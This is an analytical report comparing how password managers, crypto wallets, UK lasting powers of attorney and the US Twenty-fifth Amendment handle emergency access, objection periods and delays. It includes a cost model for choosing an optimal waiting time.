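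Bitwarden couldn't do this alone, because the company that runs Maria's mailbox decides what she can delete. That company would also have to stop filters and forwarding rules from hiding the message, and prevent advertisers from marking their own messages as sticky. A service can more easily make a notice persist inside its own product, as Bitkey does with the banner that warns an owner about an inheritance claim. Someone who has only broken into the owner's email can't delete the banner, but an owner who rarely opens the app won't see it. Neither kind of notice helps while Maria is trekking without a signal.

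### Which credential to prefer

Maram and colleagues also propose ranking the credentials that a customer uses to reach her bank account. A ranking settles the dispute between Maria, who has her password, and the burglar, who has her phone. Some existing systems rank credentials implicitly. In an Argent wallet with a single guardian, for example, the owner's key can cancel whatever the guardian starts.

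Preferring the credential that is least likely to fall into the wrong hands can give the wrong answer about who the owner is. If someone copies Maria's password, she usually still knows it, so she can win by showing the phone as well. How the credentials rank matters only when each side has one that the other lacks.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a thief has a customer's password, but only a 1 per cent chance that he has it and she doesn't, and a 3 per cent chance that he has taken her phone. If both credentials are about equally likely to be safe, the bank should prefer the password, even though thieves obtain it more often. These invented figures would change if a thief could log in and set a new password, as Microsoft's hijackers did, because the password would then count as stolen. A bank that ranks passwords first should therefore judge a dispute by the password that was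 on record before the trouble began.

With three credentials, the bank also has to decide what to do when Maria has the highest-ranked one and the burglar has the other two. It could count credentials and use the ranking only to break ties, or let the highest-ranked credential determine the outcome. Both rules can reach the limit of 28 scenarios, so the choice again depends on which combination is more likely.

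### A better wallet, and what it costs

Maram and colleagues used one of their maximal rules to improve a popular cryptocurrency wallet, and then implemented it. This is good evidence that a developer can build such a rule, but whether it makes savings safer depends on how owners respond to its notices.

If any two of a wallet's three keys can spend immediately, the owner wins in 16 of 64 scenarios. She could win in 28 if every request had to wait and the system then compared the keys each side had shown. The extra 12 include the three in which she has only one key left and the thief has none, and the three in which she still has all her keys but the thief has copied two.

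To gain that last group, the wallet would have to delay even payments with two valid signatures, because a thief with two copied keys can produce both. An owner who pays for groceries from the wallet would not accept this delay. The wallet could instead let anyone with two keys spend immediately and make only a claimant with one key wait, roughly as Bitkey does. With a ranking to settle ties between claimants who each hold one key, this design would succeed in 22 scenarios.

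| Rule for three keys | Owner always answers in time | Notices never reach the owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Any two keys, at once** | 16 | 16 |
| **Two keys at once, one key after a wait** | 22 | 7 |
| **Any request waits, and the higher-ranked set of keys wins** | 28 | 7 |

Without notices, both delayed rules eventually let anyone with a single key take the money. The owner is then worse off than if the wallet had offered no recovery, unless she is much more likely to lose her keys than to have them copied. An owner who is often out of contact could reasonably prefer the first row.

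### What the model leaves out

Real owners answer some notices but not all. If Maria vetoed 22 per cent of false claims, the rate at which people in the study by Markert and colleagues changed their passwords, the delayed rule with two credentials would fail about 1.6 per cent of the time on Mouallem and Eyal's probabilities. That is much closer to the 2 per cent failure rate if she never vetoed a false claim than to the 0.04 per cent rate if she always did.

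The count of scenarios also doesn't measure how long success takes. Maria wins in the "safe / lost" scenario whether she gets her account back in a minute or a month, although after a month she may have missed her rent. Mouallem and Eyal object to the wait for this reason and consider it unacceptable for website logins or small payments. They also observe that many systems therefore have to decide without a dependable reply, even if waiting might make them more secure.

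In the papers' model, each credential keeps the same state throughout a dispute. In practice, Maria may recover a credential during the wait, and a burglar may obtain another one, so a longer wait helps whichever of them is better at finding new evidence.

In *Interactive Authentication*, a talk about the model, Maram argues that stating the rules formally makes real systems clearer, because companies often describe them informally. Such a statement would have helped Microsoft's users when advisers gave them conflicting answers about who could cancel a 30-day hold. But a formal rule of this kind still has only two parties, the owner and an attacker, and Daniel is neither when he asks for his sister's vault while she is in hospital.

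A designer could treat Daniel as one of Maria's credentials, which works reasonably well if she is awake and asks him to help her recover the account. If she is unconscious, he acts on his own judgement, and an honest claim can look exactly like a dishonest one made while she is trekking. Any rule based only on the messages must treat the two claims alike, for the same reason that the limit is six. The system would need evidence from somebody who knows Maria's condition to tell them apart.

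## Powers of attorney and presidential inability

Two legal arrangements let a substitute act during an emergency without waiting. In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney goes through its waiting period in advance, often years before anyone needs it. Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the Vice President take over from an incapacitated President at once, and any dispute comes afterwards. Both also involve people who may know the owner's condition, which a password manager's server can't judge.

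### Waiting in advance

A lasting power of attorney is a document that authorises one person, the attorney, to make decisions for another, the donor. The attorney doesn't have to be a lawyer. If Maria appoints Daniel as her attorney, she is the owner and he is the fallback authority.

One type of power covers property and money, and the other covers health and welfare. Mondaq's *The Importance Of Lasting Powers Of Attorney* explains that Daniel could use the property power with Maria's consent while she has mental capacity (the ability to make the decision herself), or without her consent once she has lost it. He could use the health and welfare power only after she had lost capacity.

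The person appointed under a lasting power of attorney has no authority until the Public Guardian, an official for England and Wales, has registered the document. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* and the *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations 2007* set out the procedure.

1. Maria signs the document while she has capacity. She can name up to five people who must hear about the application to register it, or choose to name nobody.
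2. An independent person certifies that she understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or pressure to make her sign. This person must have known her for at least two years or have relevant professional skills, and can't be a relative or an attorney.
3. Daniel signs.
4. Maria or Daniel notifies the people she named and applies for registration.
5. The Public Guardian writes to Daniel if Maria applied, or to Maria if Daniel applied.
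6. Four weeks later, the Public Guardian must register the power unless there is a valid objection or a defect in the document.

People who receive notice have three weeks to object. The periods used to be longer, at six weeks for registration and five for objections, according to Mental Health Law Online's summary of the 2013 amending regulations.

Silence counts as consent here too, but the wait does Maria very little harm because she is still managing her own affairs. If she registers the power this year and a car hits her in three years, Daniel will already have his authority. Argent's delay on adding a wallet guardian works the same way but lasts only 36 hours.

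### Who can object

The grounds for an objection and the official who decides it depend on who objects. The table combines the rules in the Act with a government guide, *Object to the registration of a power of attorney*.

| Who objects | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner, if an attorney applied** | Any ground she gives | Stops registration unless a court finds that she lacks the capacity to object |
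| **An attorney or named person, on a point of fact** | For example, a death, a bankruptcy, or a divorce between owner and attorney | Stops registration if the Public Guardian accepts that the fact is true, unless a court disagrees |
| **An attorney or named person, on a disputed point** | For example, fraud, pressure, the owner's lack of capacity when she signed, or an attorney acting against her interests | Goes to court, and the power stays unregistered unless the court orders otherwise |
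| **Anyone else** | An application to the court | Costs £421, though people on low incomes may pay less or nothing |

Maria's objection is a strong veto. She doesn't have to prove her reasons, and Daniel would have to show in court that she lacked the capacity to object. A judge can hear evidence about her condition, so the decision doesn't depend on who holds a password or key. The judge can also overrule an owner who objects only because she is confused, which isn't possible with Bitwarden or Bitkey.

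The rules also require the Public Guardian, if there is good reason, to arrange for someone to explain the notice in person to an owner who doesn't understand it, using simple language or visual aids if necessary. A similar explanation would help some of the people in Wei and colleagues' survey who didn't know how to respond to a security notice, but providing one for every password reset would be far too expensive.

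The notice to the people Maria named is less reliable because the applicant has to send it. If Tom were her attorney and applied to register the power, he would be responsible for warning the people most likely to stop him, much as Fibranet was responsible for asking Panix. Their three weeks would also start when he gave them notice, so the period could end before the Public Guardian had written to Maria.

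An attorney who knowingly makes a false statement in the application can go to prison for up to two years. This penalty doesn't depend on the owner responding in time, whereas a false claimant in Blackshear and colleagues' scheme forfeits fees only if the owner does.

### How long registration takes

Registration takes much longer than four weeks. The government's guide, *Register a lasting power of attorney*, gives 8 to 10 weeks for an application without mistakes. The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives an average of 45 working days, about nine weeks, against a target of 40. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Powers of Attorney* (2026), the average was 49 working days in 2024–25 and 76 the year before, while the Office was clearing a backlog.

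Only part of this time is set aside for objections. In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Powers of Attorney* (2025), the justice minister Sarah Sackman said the Office's eight-week aim included the four-week notice period. The rest is mostly paperwork, which could be processed faster without reducing anyone's time to object.

Mistakes can make the wait longer. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Lasting Power of Attorney* reports that the Office of the Public Guardian rejected just under 50,000 applications in 2024–25. The Office lets some applicants correct the form and apply again within three months for £46, half the usual fee. An owner who applies while she is well usually has time to start again.

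### Families who apply too late

Suppose Maria signed the document but didn't register it, and then a car hit her. Daniel could still apply to register it, because she had capacity when she signed, but he couldn't use it for about nine weeks, too late to pay the rent due on Friday. Maria, unconscious in hospital, couldn't read the notice or object, so the wait would delay Daniel during the emergency without giving her a usable veto. The people she named could still object. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Managing LPA registration delays* (2021) advised people to register before they needed the power, which avoids this problem.

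If Maria had lost capacity without signing a power of attorney, she could no longer create one, and Daniel would have to ask the Court of Protection, which deals with the affairs of people who lack capacity, to appoint him as her deputy. The press release *LPA pricing gap*, from the online service yourLPA, cites Ministry of Justice figures showing that applications for deputies to manage property and money took an average of 24 weeks in 2025. It also lists a court fee of £432, an assessment fee of £100 and supervision fees that usually cost £320 a year. The company sells powers of attorney, so it benefits if the alternative looks bad, but the 24-week average comes from official figures.

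Neither late application would help much if Maria were unconscious for only two weeks, because she would probably wake up long before either one succeeded. A power of attorney helps in a short emergency only if the owner has already registered it.

Which?'s *Helping a relative with their bank account* reports that, of 849 people surveyed who help someone manage money, 54 per cent had no formal authority and 26 per cent had received passwords and security codes from the person they helped. A slow formal process can make owners less safe if it leads families to share passwords instead, because password sharing gives the owner no notice or veto.

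### What an early objection period misses

Suppose Maria registered a power of attorney naming Tom while they lived together, and forgot to cancel it after they separated. Six years later she leaves for her ten-day trek, and Tom takes the document to her bank. The law doesn't require anyone to tell Maria that he is using the power for the first time. The people she named don't get a new chance to object either, because their three weeks ended six years earlier, when they may have had no reason to distrust Tom.

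The older enduring power of attorney, still governed by Schedule 4 to the 2005 Act, works differently. The attorney must apply to register it when he believes the owner is losing or has lost capacity. He must also notify the owner and some of her relatives, so people who know her can object near the time he needs the power. While the application is pending, he has limited authority to maintain her or prevent loss to her estate, which would probably cover Maria's rent.

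When an attorney first acts under a lasting power, the bank may be the only check. Hargreaves Lansdown's *How to register a lasting power of attorney with a bank* warns that a bank may freeze the owner's account while it verifies the document. The freeze can delay Daniel when he needs to pay a bill, even though Maria completed the official wait years ago. An online government service lets banks verify newer powers in minutes. But the bank mainly checks that the power is valid and that Tom is the attorney, and both would be true.

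Maria can cancel the power at any time while she has capacity. This gives her years to change her mind about Tom, but she has to remember that the power exists, since no notice prompts her to reconsider it. She could also appoint Daniel and Tom jointly, so neither could act without the other. That would block most of Tom's false claims, but Daniel could not pay the rent if Tom refused to sign.

Registration doesn't reliably find defects in the document. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR, HR and MH* reports a 2026 case in which the Court of Protection cancelled six registered powers belonging to three people. The man who had certified all six had a conviction for fraudulent trading, and his training consisted of 33.5 hours of basic estate planning. He had checked whether one owner was under pressure only by asking him while relatives were nearby. Another 24 cases were waiting for the outcome.

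Hunters Law's *Lasting Powers Of Attorney* (2026), a comment on the case, notes that such problems may emerge only when an attorney first uses the power, and by then the owner may be unable to make another. This happened to one of the three owners, for whom the court arranged an interim deputy. Even a careful objection period can miss a defect if the people notified don't know what to look for.

### Investigating after the handover

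Once an attorney is acting, anyone can report a concern to the Office of the Public Guardian. In Parallel Parliament's *Lasting Power of Attorney Debate* (2025), Sackman says that the Office can ask banks and doctors for information and ask the attorney to explain his decisions, and that the Court of Protection can suspend or remove him and freeze bank accounts.

Sackman called abuse relatively rare. The Office received 13,183 concerns in 2025–26, or roughly one for every 800 of the 10.6 million powers on the register. This rate probably understates the problem, because an owner who has lost capacity may not notice that money is missing. In the same debate, also reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP described receiving hundreds of testimonies about attorneys who had stolen or misused an owner's money.

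The Office accepted 28 per cent of the concerns for investigation. It completed 97 per cent of its safeguarding assessments, which check for urgent risks, within two days, but a full investigation took an average of 198 working days, or about nine months, against a target of 70. Sackman told MPs that 24 per cent of completed investigations in 2024–25 had led to court action, but the Office has since corrected this to 11 per cent. The figure for 2025–26 was 13 per cent.

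A dishonest attorney may therefore keep control for months unless someone persuades the court to suspend him sooner. The Office's oversight also ends if the owner dies, which is a serious limit because many owners are old and an investigation can take most of a year.

### The Powers of Attorney Act 2023

The *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* would correct some weaknesses in registration. The Public Guardian would notify everyone, including the people the owner had named, so a dishonest attorney could no longer skip those notices. Regulations could require identity checks. Other people, such as a neighbour or a local authority, could object directly to the Public Guardian instead of having to go to court.

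Only the owner could apply for registration. Tom could no longer start the process himself, but Daniel also couldn't register a document that Maria had signed and left in a drawer. If she lost capacity before applying, he would presumably have to ask the court to make him her deputy. According to Legal Futures' *Digital LPAs to be registered in two weeks under reform plan*, an earlier consultation proposed having owners apply as soon as everyone had signed and cutting the time for most registrations from 40 days to 14.

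These changes are not yet in force. In *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, Ridley-Hughes and Hayton expected the rest of the Act to take effect in early 2026, but an official copy from June 2026 still marked the changes as prospective. In July, the Office reported that it was still working on the design and legislation needed to begin live tests of the new service. The only part of the Act that has changed practice lets chartered legal executives, a type of lawyer, certify copies of a power of attorney.

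None of these changes would give Maria a new notice when Tom first used the power. They would make it harder to register a false or defective document, but would do little about an attorney who became untrustworthy afterwards.

### Immediate handover to the Vice President

The original US Constitution allowed the Vice President to take over if the President was unable to serve, but it didn't specify who should decide whether he was unable. James Garfield lay wounded for more than two months in 1881 before he died, and Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in 1919 with well over a year of his term left. Neither Vice President took over while the President was incapacitated. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, provides a procedure, and its Section 4 covers a President who can't or won't hand over power himself.

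1. The Vice President and a majority of the heads of the executive departments sign a written declaration that the President is unable to do the job. With 15 departments, that means eight department heads. Congress can give their role to another body by law, but has never done so.
2. They send the declaration to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President pro tempore of the Senate. The Vice President immediately becomes Acting President.
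3. The President can send Congress his own declaration that he is able to serve.
4. The Vice President and a majority of the department heads then have four days to contest this. If they don't, the President takes back his powers.
5. If they do, Congress must decide, and must meet within 48 hours if it is not in session. It has 21 days from receiving the second declaration, or from the deadline for meeting if it was not in session.
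6. The Vice President remains in charge only if two-thirds of both the House and the Senate find that the President is unable to serve. Otherwise the President returns.

The Vice President stays in charge if the President is unconscious and sends nothing. If the President declares that he is able to serve, those who declared him unable must contest this within four days and then win the vote in both houses of Congress. If they or Congress miss a deadline, the President gets his powers back.

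The President also has no deadline for his first objection. If he were unconscious for six weeks, he could still reclaim the office when he woke up, as long as his term had not ended. But Maria would lose her Bitwarden vault on the seventh day, whatever her reason for not replying.

### Who holds power during the dispute

Power passes first because even a short gap can be dangerous. The President commands the armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, and may have only minutes to respond to an attack. If the President were in a coma and the Vice President had to wait seven days to take over, nobody would have clear authority to order a response.

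The Vice President keeps power while Congress considers the dispute. The wording is less clear about the four days before that, because the President "shall resume" his powers unless the Vice President and department heads send a second declaration of his inability in time. The usual reading, which fits what the drafters told Congress, is that the Vice President stays in charge during those days too. Otherwise the President could briefly return to power and dismiss the department heads before they signed the second declaration.

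On this reading, a healthy President could be out of power for 25 days after objecting, or 27 if Congress had to assemble first. In the systems with a waiting period, an owner who answers immediately can usually stop a false claim, but under Section 4 even a President who objects within the hour may wait weeks to get his powers back.

### What replaces the delay

Section 4 protects the President mainly by making a false claim of inability hard to start and sustain. The Vice President needs the signatures of department heads, whom the President chose. They also have far more information about the President's condition than a server has about Maria's. The public would learn of a takeover almost at once, so the President's supporters could respond even if he couldn't.

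The vote required in Congress also favors the President. If every member voted, the Vice President would need 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. Impeachment, the ordinary way to remove a President for misconduct, requires two-thirds of the Senate but only a simple majority of the House. A Vice President who seized power from a healthy President would therefore find it very hard to keep.

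The same safeguards can block a genuine claim. Department heads who owe their jobs to the President may refuse to sign even when he is clearly unfit, and the Vice President may worry about looking disloyal. If Congress sided with the Vice President, the amendment's wording wouldn't prevent the President from sending another declaration later and restarting the contest.

Nobody has invoked Section 4. White House staff prepared the documents in 1981, while Ronald Reagan was in surgery for a gunshot wound, but the Vice President and Cabinet never signed them. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to use Section 4 against Donald Trump, and Pence refused. Presidents have handed over power voluntarily under Section 3 of the amendment, including George W. Bush in 2002 and 2007 and Joe Biden in 2021, each for a few hours during a medical procedure.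 Those handovers were closer to Maria approving Daniel's request herself, so we can learn little from them about how a disputed one would go.

### Assets that nobody can get back

A lasting power of attorney works best when somebody can freeze or recover what the attorney controls. If Maria's attorney, Tom, moves money from her bank account to his own, a court may be able to freeze it before he spends it. If he uses the power to get her cryptocurrency keys, he can transfer the cryptocurrency in minutes. A court could still remove him and order him to repay her, but it couldn't reverse the transfer, and he might have hidden or spent the money by then.

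The early wait can't prevent this, because it tested only Tom's appointment, not his later use of the power. Maria could reduce the risk by restricting the power in the document, for example by excluding her cryptocurrency and keeping it in a wallet with its own waiting period. Daniel could still use the power to pay her rent from her bank account.

Section 4 can return power to the President but can't undo everything the Acting President did in the meantime. He might have ordered a military strike or pardoned a friend, and the returning President couldn't reverse either. The amendment allows this risk because leaving nobody in charge could be worse. However, the Acting President can't use his temporary powers to make himself President permanently, and he still has to win a vote in Congress to stay in charge if the President disputes the inability.

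A cryptocurrency wallet offers no such protection. If Tom gained immediate control under a rule like Section 4, he could transfer everything to himself before Maria objected. Even if her friends then voted unanimously to return the wallet, it would be empty. The rule would also fail to protect secrets, since Tom could copy her password vault on the first day.

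## Calculating how long to wait

Bitwarden lets each owner choose a waiting period, while Bitkey sets seven days for everyone who replaces a lost key. Whoever sets the period has to weigh the takeovers a longer wait would prevent against the harm it would do to genuine claimants. A small model can make this trade-off explicit. It is this report's own illustration, and most of its inputs are guesses.

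### The cost of a waiting period

Let T be the length of the wait in hours. The model also needs:

- **p**, the share of claims that are false
- **L**, the loss from a takeover
- **c**, the cost of each hour of delay to a genuine claimant
- **m**, the share of owners who would ever respond to a false claim
- **F(T)**, the share of those owners who respond within T hours

Owners veto a fraction mF(T) of false claims, and the rest succeed. The expected cost of a claim is therefore

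Cost(T) = pL(1 − mF(T)) + (1 − p)cT

The part before the plus sign is the expected loss from takeovers, and the part after it is the cost of keeping genuine claimants waiting.

Now suppose the wait becomes one hour longer. The cost of delay rises by (1 − p)c. The expected loss from takeovers falls by pLm times the slope of F, which is the share of responding owners who reply in that extra hour. The best wait is the point at which the two are equal:

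pLm × (slope of F at T) = (1 − p)c

The best wait lasts until another hour would cost more than it saves. Multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect on the best wait as dividing the hourly cost of waiting by ten.

### How quickly owners respond

The Google hijacking study by Bursztein, Benko and colleagues gives two points for F, since 22 per cent of owners recovered their accounts within 1 hour and 50 per cent within 13. This curve passes through both:

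F(T) = 1 − exp(−(T/32.5)^0.4)

It rises steeply in the first few hours and then flattens. The last column of the table assumes that 80 per cent of owners would eventually respond.

| Wait | Example | Responding owners who have replied | False claims stopped if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 hours** | Shortest Google hold in its older guide | 40% | 32% |
| **36 hours** | Argent's guardian recovery | 65% | 52% |
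| **5 days** | Domain transfer | 81% | 65% |
| **7 days** | Bitkey's key replacement | 85% | 68% |
| **30 days** | Microsoft's hold | 97% | 77% |

These percentages are rough, because the study timed account recoveries rather than vetoes, and only for accounts that Google had returned. Its chart of recovery times ends at about 35 hours, so the figures for longer waits are extrapolations. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two points, so the good fit is little evidence that the curve is right. Another common curve, the log-logistic, fits the same points but gives 78 per cent at 7 days and 88 per cent at 30.

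### Three worked examples

Suppose 5 per cent of claims are false and a takeover based on a false claim costs $10,000. With no wait, the expected cost is $500 per claim.

| Situation | m | c | Best wait | Cost per claim at the best wait | Cost per claim at 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent need** | 0.8 | $5 | 11.5 hours | $361 | $956 |
| **Ordinary need** | 0.8 | $0.50 | 4.5 days | $231 | $238 |
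| **Ordinary need, but attackers choose moments of absence** | 0.2 | $0.50 | 31 hours | $452 | $494 |

A seven-day wait costs nearly twice as much as no wait when the need is urgent. When the need is ordinary, it costs only $7 more than the best wait, so an error of a couple of days does little harm. With the log-logistic curve, the best wait in the ordinary case would fall from 4.5 days to about 3.5.

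In the last row, attackers strike when owners can't respond. The best wait falls from 4.5 days to 31 hours, even though the danger is greater, because each extra day still delays every genuine claimant while far fewer owners can respond in that time. The best wait then removes only about a tenth of the expected cost, compared with more than half when 80 per cent of owners respond.

This result assumes that no wait is long enough for the missing owners to respond. Maria, however, will be back from her trek on day 10. Suppose every false claim begins on the first day of such a trek, and 80 per cent of owners veto it as soon as they return. A nine-day wait would stop no false claims. If each hour of delay cost genuine claimants $0.50, a wait of just over ten days would cut the expected cost to about $214. At $5 an hour, the same wait would raise it to about $1,240, and the service would do better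 not to wait at all.

*Phoenix* describes an earlier cryptocurrency vault with a simpler rule: the owner is safe from unauthorised withdrawals if she checks the vault once in every delay period. Under that rule, Maria should set the wait to the longest time she expects to go without checking. This is good advice for a vault from which only she makes payments, but it doesn't account for the harm the wait would do to Daniel in an emergency.

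A long wait can also cost more than it saves when owners respond slowly. If owners vetoed claims as slowly as people in the LinkedIn study reset their passwords, extending the wait from 1 day to 11.5 days would stop only about 8 per cent more of the false claims. For each claim, that would save about $40 in takeover losses but add about $120 in delay costs, even if an hour of delay cost only $0.50.

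The share of false claims matters as much as anything else in the formula, and it is hard to know. If it were 1 per cent instead of 5, the best wait in the ordinary case would fall from 4.5 days to about one day. The share may also depend on the length of the wait, since some thieves will not attempt a claim that takes a month. The model leaves out this deterrent effect, so it may undervalue long waits.

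### Deadlines and deaths

In the model, every hour of delay costs the same, which is rarely true in emergencies. Daniel can pay Maria's rent as late as Friday without doing any harm. Suppose, then, that delay costs nothing for four days and a fixed sum after that. With a four-day wait, the expected loss from takeovers is about $186 a claim. Even an endless wait could not reduce it below $100, because a fifth of owners never respond. Waiting past the deadline therefore saves at most $86, and is a mistake if missing the rent costs more than that.

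Claimants to a real service have many different deadlines, so access gradually becomes useless to more of them as the wait gets longer. Some deadlines leave almost no time for a veto. If a doctor needs the list of Maria's medicines within three hours, a wait that short would stop only about 26 per cent of false claims. It makes more sense to give Daniel the list immediately and keep the rest of the vault closed.

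Delay usually costs less after a death. At $0.05 an hour, or $1.20 a day, the best wait is about three weeks. Bitkey's six-month wait for an heir is hard to justify with the model, because it would be best only if a year's delay cost about $2 for every $10,000 at stake. The likely reason for the mismatch is that the response curve describes people who were well enough to recover an email account, while Bitkey has to allow for an owner in a coma, who may be unable to respond for months.

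A long wait may also cause the owner little trouble because they have another way to use the asset. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* gives this as a second reason for its one-year challenge period. Owners who can still spend their coins in the usual way don't have to wait, and they can defeat a false claim by spending the coins. At worst, a thief forces them to spend them earlier than planned.

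### Limited powers at once, full control later

A system could give Daniel enough power to deal with the emergency and make him wait for the rest. Suppose he can spend $500 immediately, and spending it reduces the cost of further delay from $5 an hour to $0.50. A false claimant could take the $500 before anyone objects, but couldn't access the remaining $9,500 until the waiting period ended.

The best wait for full control is then about 4.3 days, and the expected cost falls from $361 to $247 a claim. Both sides gain, because honest claimants can pay urgent bills and owners have 4.3 days to respond instead of 11.5 hours. The advantage would disappear if the allowance exceeded about $4,200, or if it didn't meet the urgent need.

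However, quick money may attract thieves who would not have waited for the rest. If the allowance doubled the share of false claims to 10 per cent, the expected cost would rise to about $426, more than the cost of delaying everything. A service should therefore keep the allowance small or restrict it to uses such as paying an existing landlord.

*Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) applies a similar idea to an owner's savings. It recommends splitting the money among several time-locked transactions and releasing it at a limited rate, because that rate determines the most a thief can take. If Tom could withdraw $500 at once and another $500 each week, he would have $1,000 by the time Maria returned from her trek and could stop him. Under a seven-day wait followed by full control, he would have had everything. A spending limit can't protect secrets, so a password manager would have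 to open selected items instead.

### Early release on stronger proof

Another remedy is to skip the wait for claimants who can prove their case. In the urgent example, if 80 per cent of genuine claimants but only 5 per cent of false ones can pass a check immediately, the best wait for everyone else rises from 11.5 hours to about 57, and the expected cost falls from $361 to $283.

The longer wait is reasonable for people who fail the check because 20 per cent of their claims are false, compared with 5 per cent of all claims. The check doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, early release would reduce the total loss as long as the check let through fewer than about a third of false claims.

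But the check must show that the claimant is the right person to act for the owner. A hospital letter could show that Maria is unconscious and needs somebody to act for her, but not that Tom should, and he might be able to get one as easily as Daniel. The letter would also show that she can't veto his claim, so releasing the vault early on that evidence alone would remove the wait just when she was most vulnerable. A better check would also require a court order or another trusted contact's agreement.

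The British government considered early release for lasting powers of attorney and decided against it. The Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Power of Attorney* (2021) assessed an urgent service for people who could show they were about to lose mental capacity. A 2020 survey found that about 25 per cent of solicitors' clients had some degree of urgency, and the Office of the Public Guardian received 5 to 10 calls a day asking it to speed up an application. Families wanted to pay care home fees, make healthcare decisions or sell property.

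The ministry thought an urgent service would probably have to drop the objection period, and it doubted that other safeguards could replace it. Applicants would have needed medical evidence, and an assessment of capacity cost £125 to £225. Staff would also have had to check that evidence by hand, which might have slowed applications for everyone else. The example above leaves out this expense and these delays because it assumes the check is free and instant. The ministry preferred to make the ordinary service faster.

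Cryptocurrency developers have proposed using a different kind of evidence to shorten the wait. A rollup is a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum and records the results there. In an optimistic rollup, a result stands unless somebody proves it wrong during a challenge period, often seven days. This period has to be long because an attacker might block the objections. *Reducing challenge times in rollups* proposes an automated test for such blocking. If the test shows with high confidence that nobody has been blocking transactions, the rollup can accept the result sooner. If the test is inconclusive, the full wait applies.

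This test checks whether an objection could have got through, not whether the claim is true. A password manager could do something similar by shortening the wait once Maria had opened the app, seen Daniel's request and chosen not to refuse it. That would help if she were well but had forgotten her approval settings, for example. It would not help Daniel while she was unconscious, because the service would have no evidence that she had seen the request.

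### How designers have chosen the length

The closest published model, in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025), concerns keys rather than notices. It describes a wallet that requires some fraction of its keys for each payment. A higher fraction makes theft harder but makes the owner more likely to lock herself out. Ray and Saraswathi assume that the chance of having enough keys falls as the required fraction rises, at a rate a for the owner and b for the attacker. The best fraction is then √((b − a)/ab). With a = 1 and b = 2.5, values they use in a chart, it is about 0.77, between three keys out of four and four out of five.

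Ray and Saraswathi also let the requirement change after a set time. A company might need two of three executives' keys at first, any one of them after a year, and only the chairman's key after five years. If both the owner's and the attacker's access fades over time, the requirement should fall, and the first stage should last longer when the keys are more secure or easier for the owner to keep. If the attacker gains access faster than the owner loses it, the requirement should rise instead. Like the cost formula, their model balances theft against lockout, but it doesn't include notices or vetoes, so it can't show how long an owner needs to respond.

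Rollups usually have a seven-day waiting period, for which Three Sigma found "no solid justification". *Stage 1 update*, a post on the forum of L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, justifies it as about six days for the community to detect a serious attack on Ethereum and organise a response, plus one day for honest challengers to object. The six days are an estimate, and the post is about reducing the minimum from seven days to five. Still, a wallet company could sensibly copy the method of adding the time needed to notice a problem to the time needed to act.

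A fixed period also treats small and large sums alike. The documentation for Arbitrum, a rollup, gives 6.4 days as an example and acknowledges that this may protect low-value transactions more than they need. *Challenging Periods Reimagined* proposes a wait long enough that blocking every objection would cost an attacker as much as the transactions were worth. At one set of network prices, the wait was 88 hours for a batch worth $400 million.

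The cost formula also gives longer waits for larger sums, but the reason is that more is at stake, not that blocking objections is expensive. With the other figures from the ordinary case, the best wait is 11.5 hours for $1,000 and about three weeks for $100,000. Bitkey and Argent could scale their waits this way, since their software can measure a balance. Bitwarden can't read the contents of Maria's vault, so she would have to judge its value herself.

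Password managers, online account providers and wallet companies do not appear to have published how many claims they receive, how many are false or how many owners veto them. The best available count comes from powers of attorney. The Ministry of Justice reports 277 objections to the Public Guardian in 2019–20 and 47 to the court in 2019. The Public Guardian received just under 920,000 applications in 2019–20, so there was roughly one objection for every 2,800 applications.

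*Transforming the Services of the Office of the Public Guardian* said the ministry's planned 2013 cut in the waiting period would make registration quicker while keeping "adequate safeguards". In 2021 the ministry considered a further cut, from four weeks to two, combined with a chance to object while the owner was still preparing the document. It warned that two weeks might be too short for people to hear about an application and respond, especially around bank holidays. It could not put a monetary value on any of the options, partly because abuse is hidden.

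The low number of objections doesn't settle the question either. In the model, the share of claims that owners veto is p × m × F(T), so a small number could mean that few applications are false or that few people notice the false ones. If false applications are rare, a shorter wait would do little harm. If people are failing to notice them, better notices are needed, and a longer wait might not help. To find out which is true, the Public Guardian would have to investigate a random sample of applications that nobody objected to.
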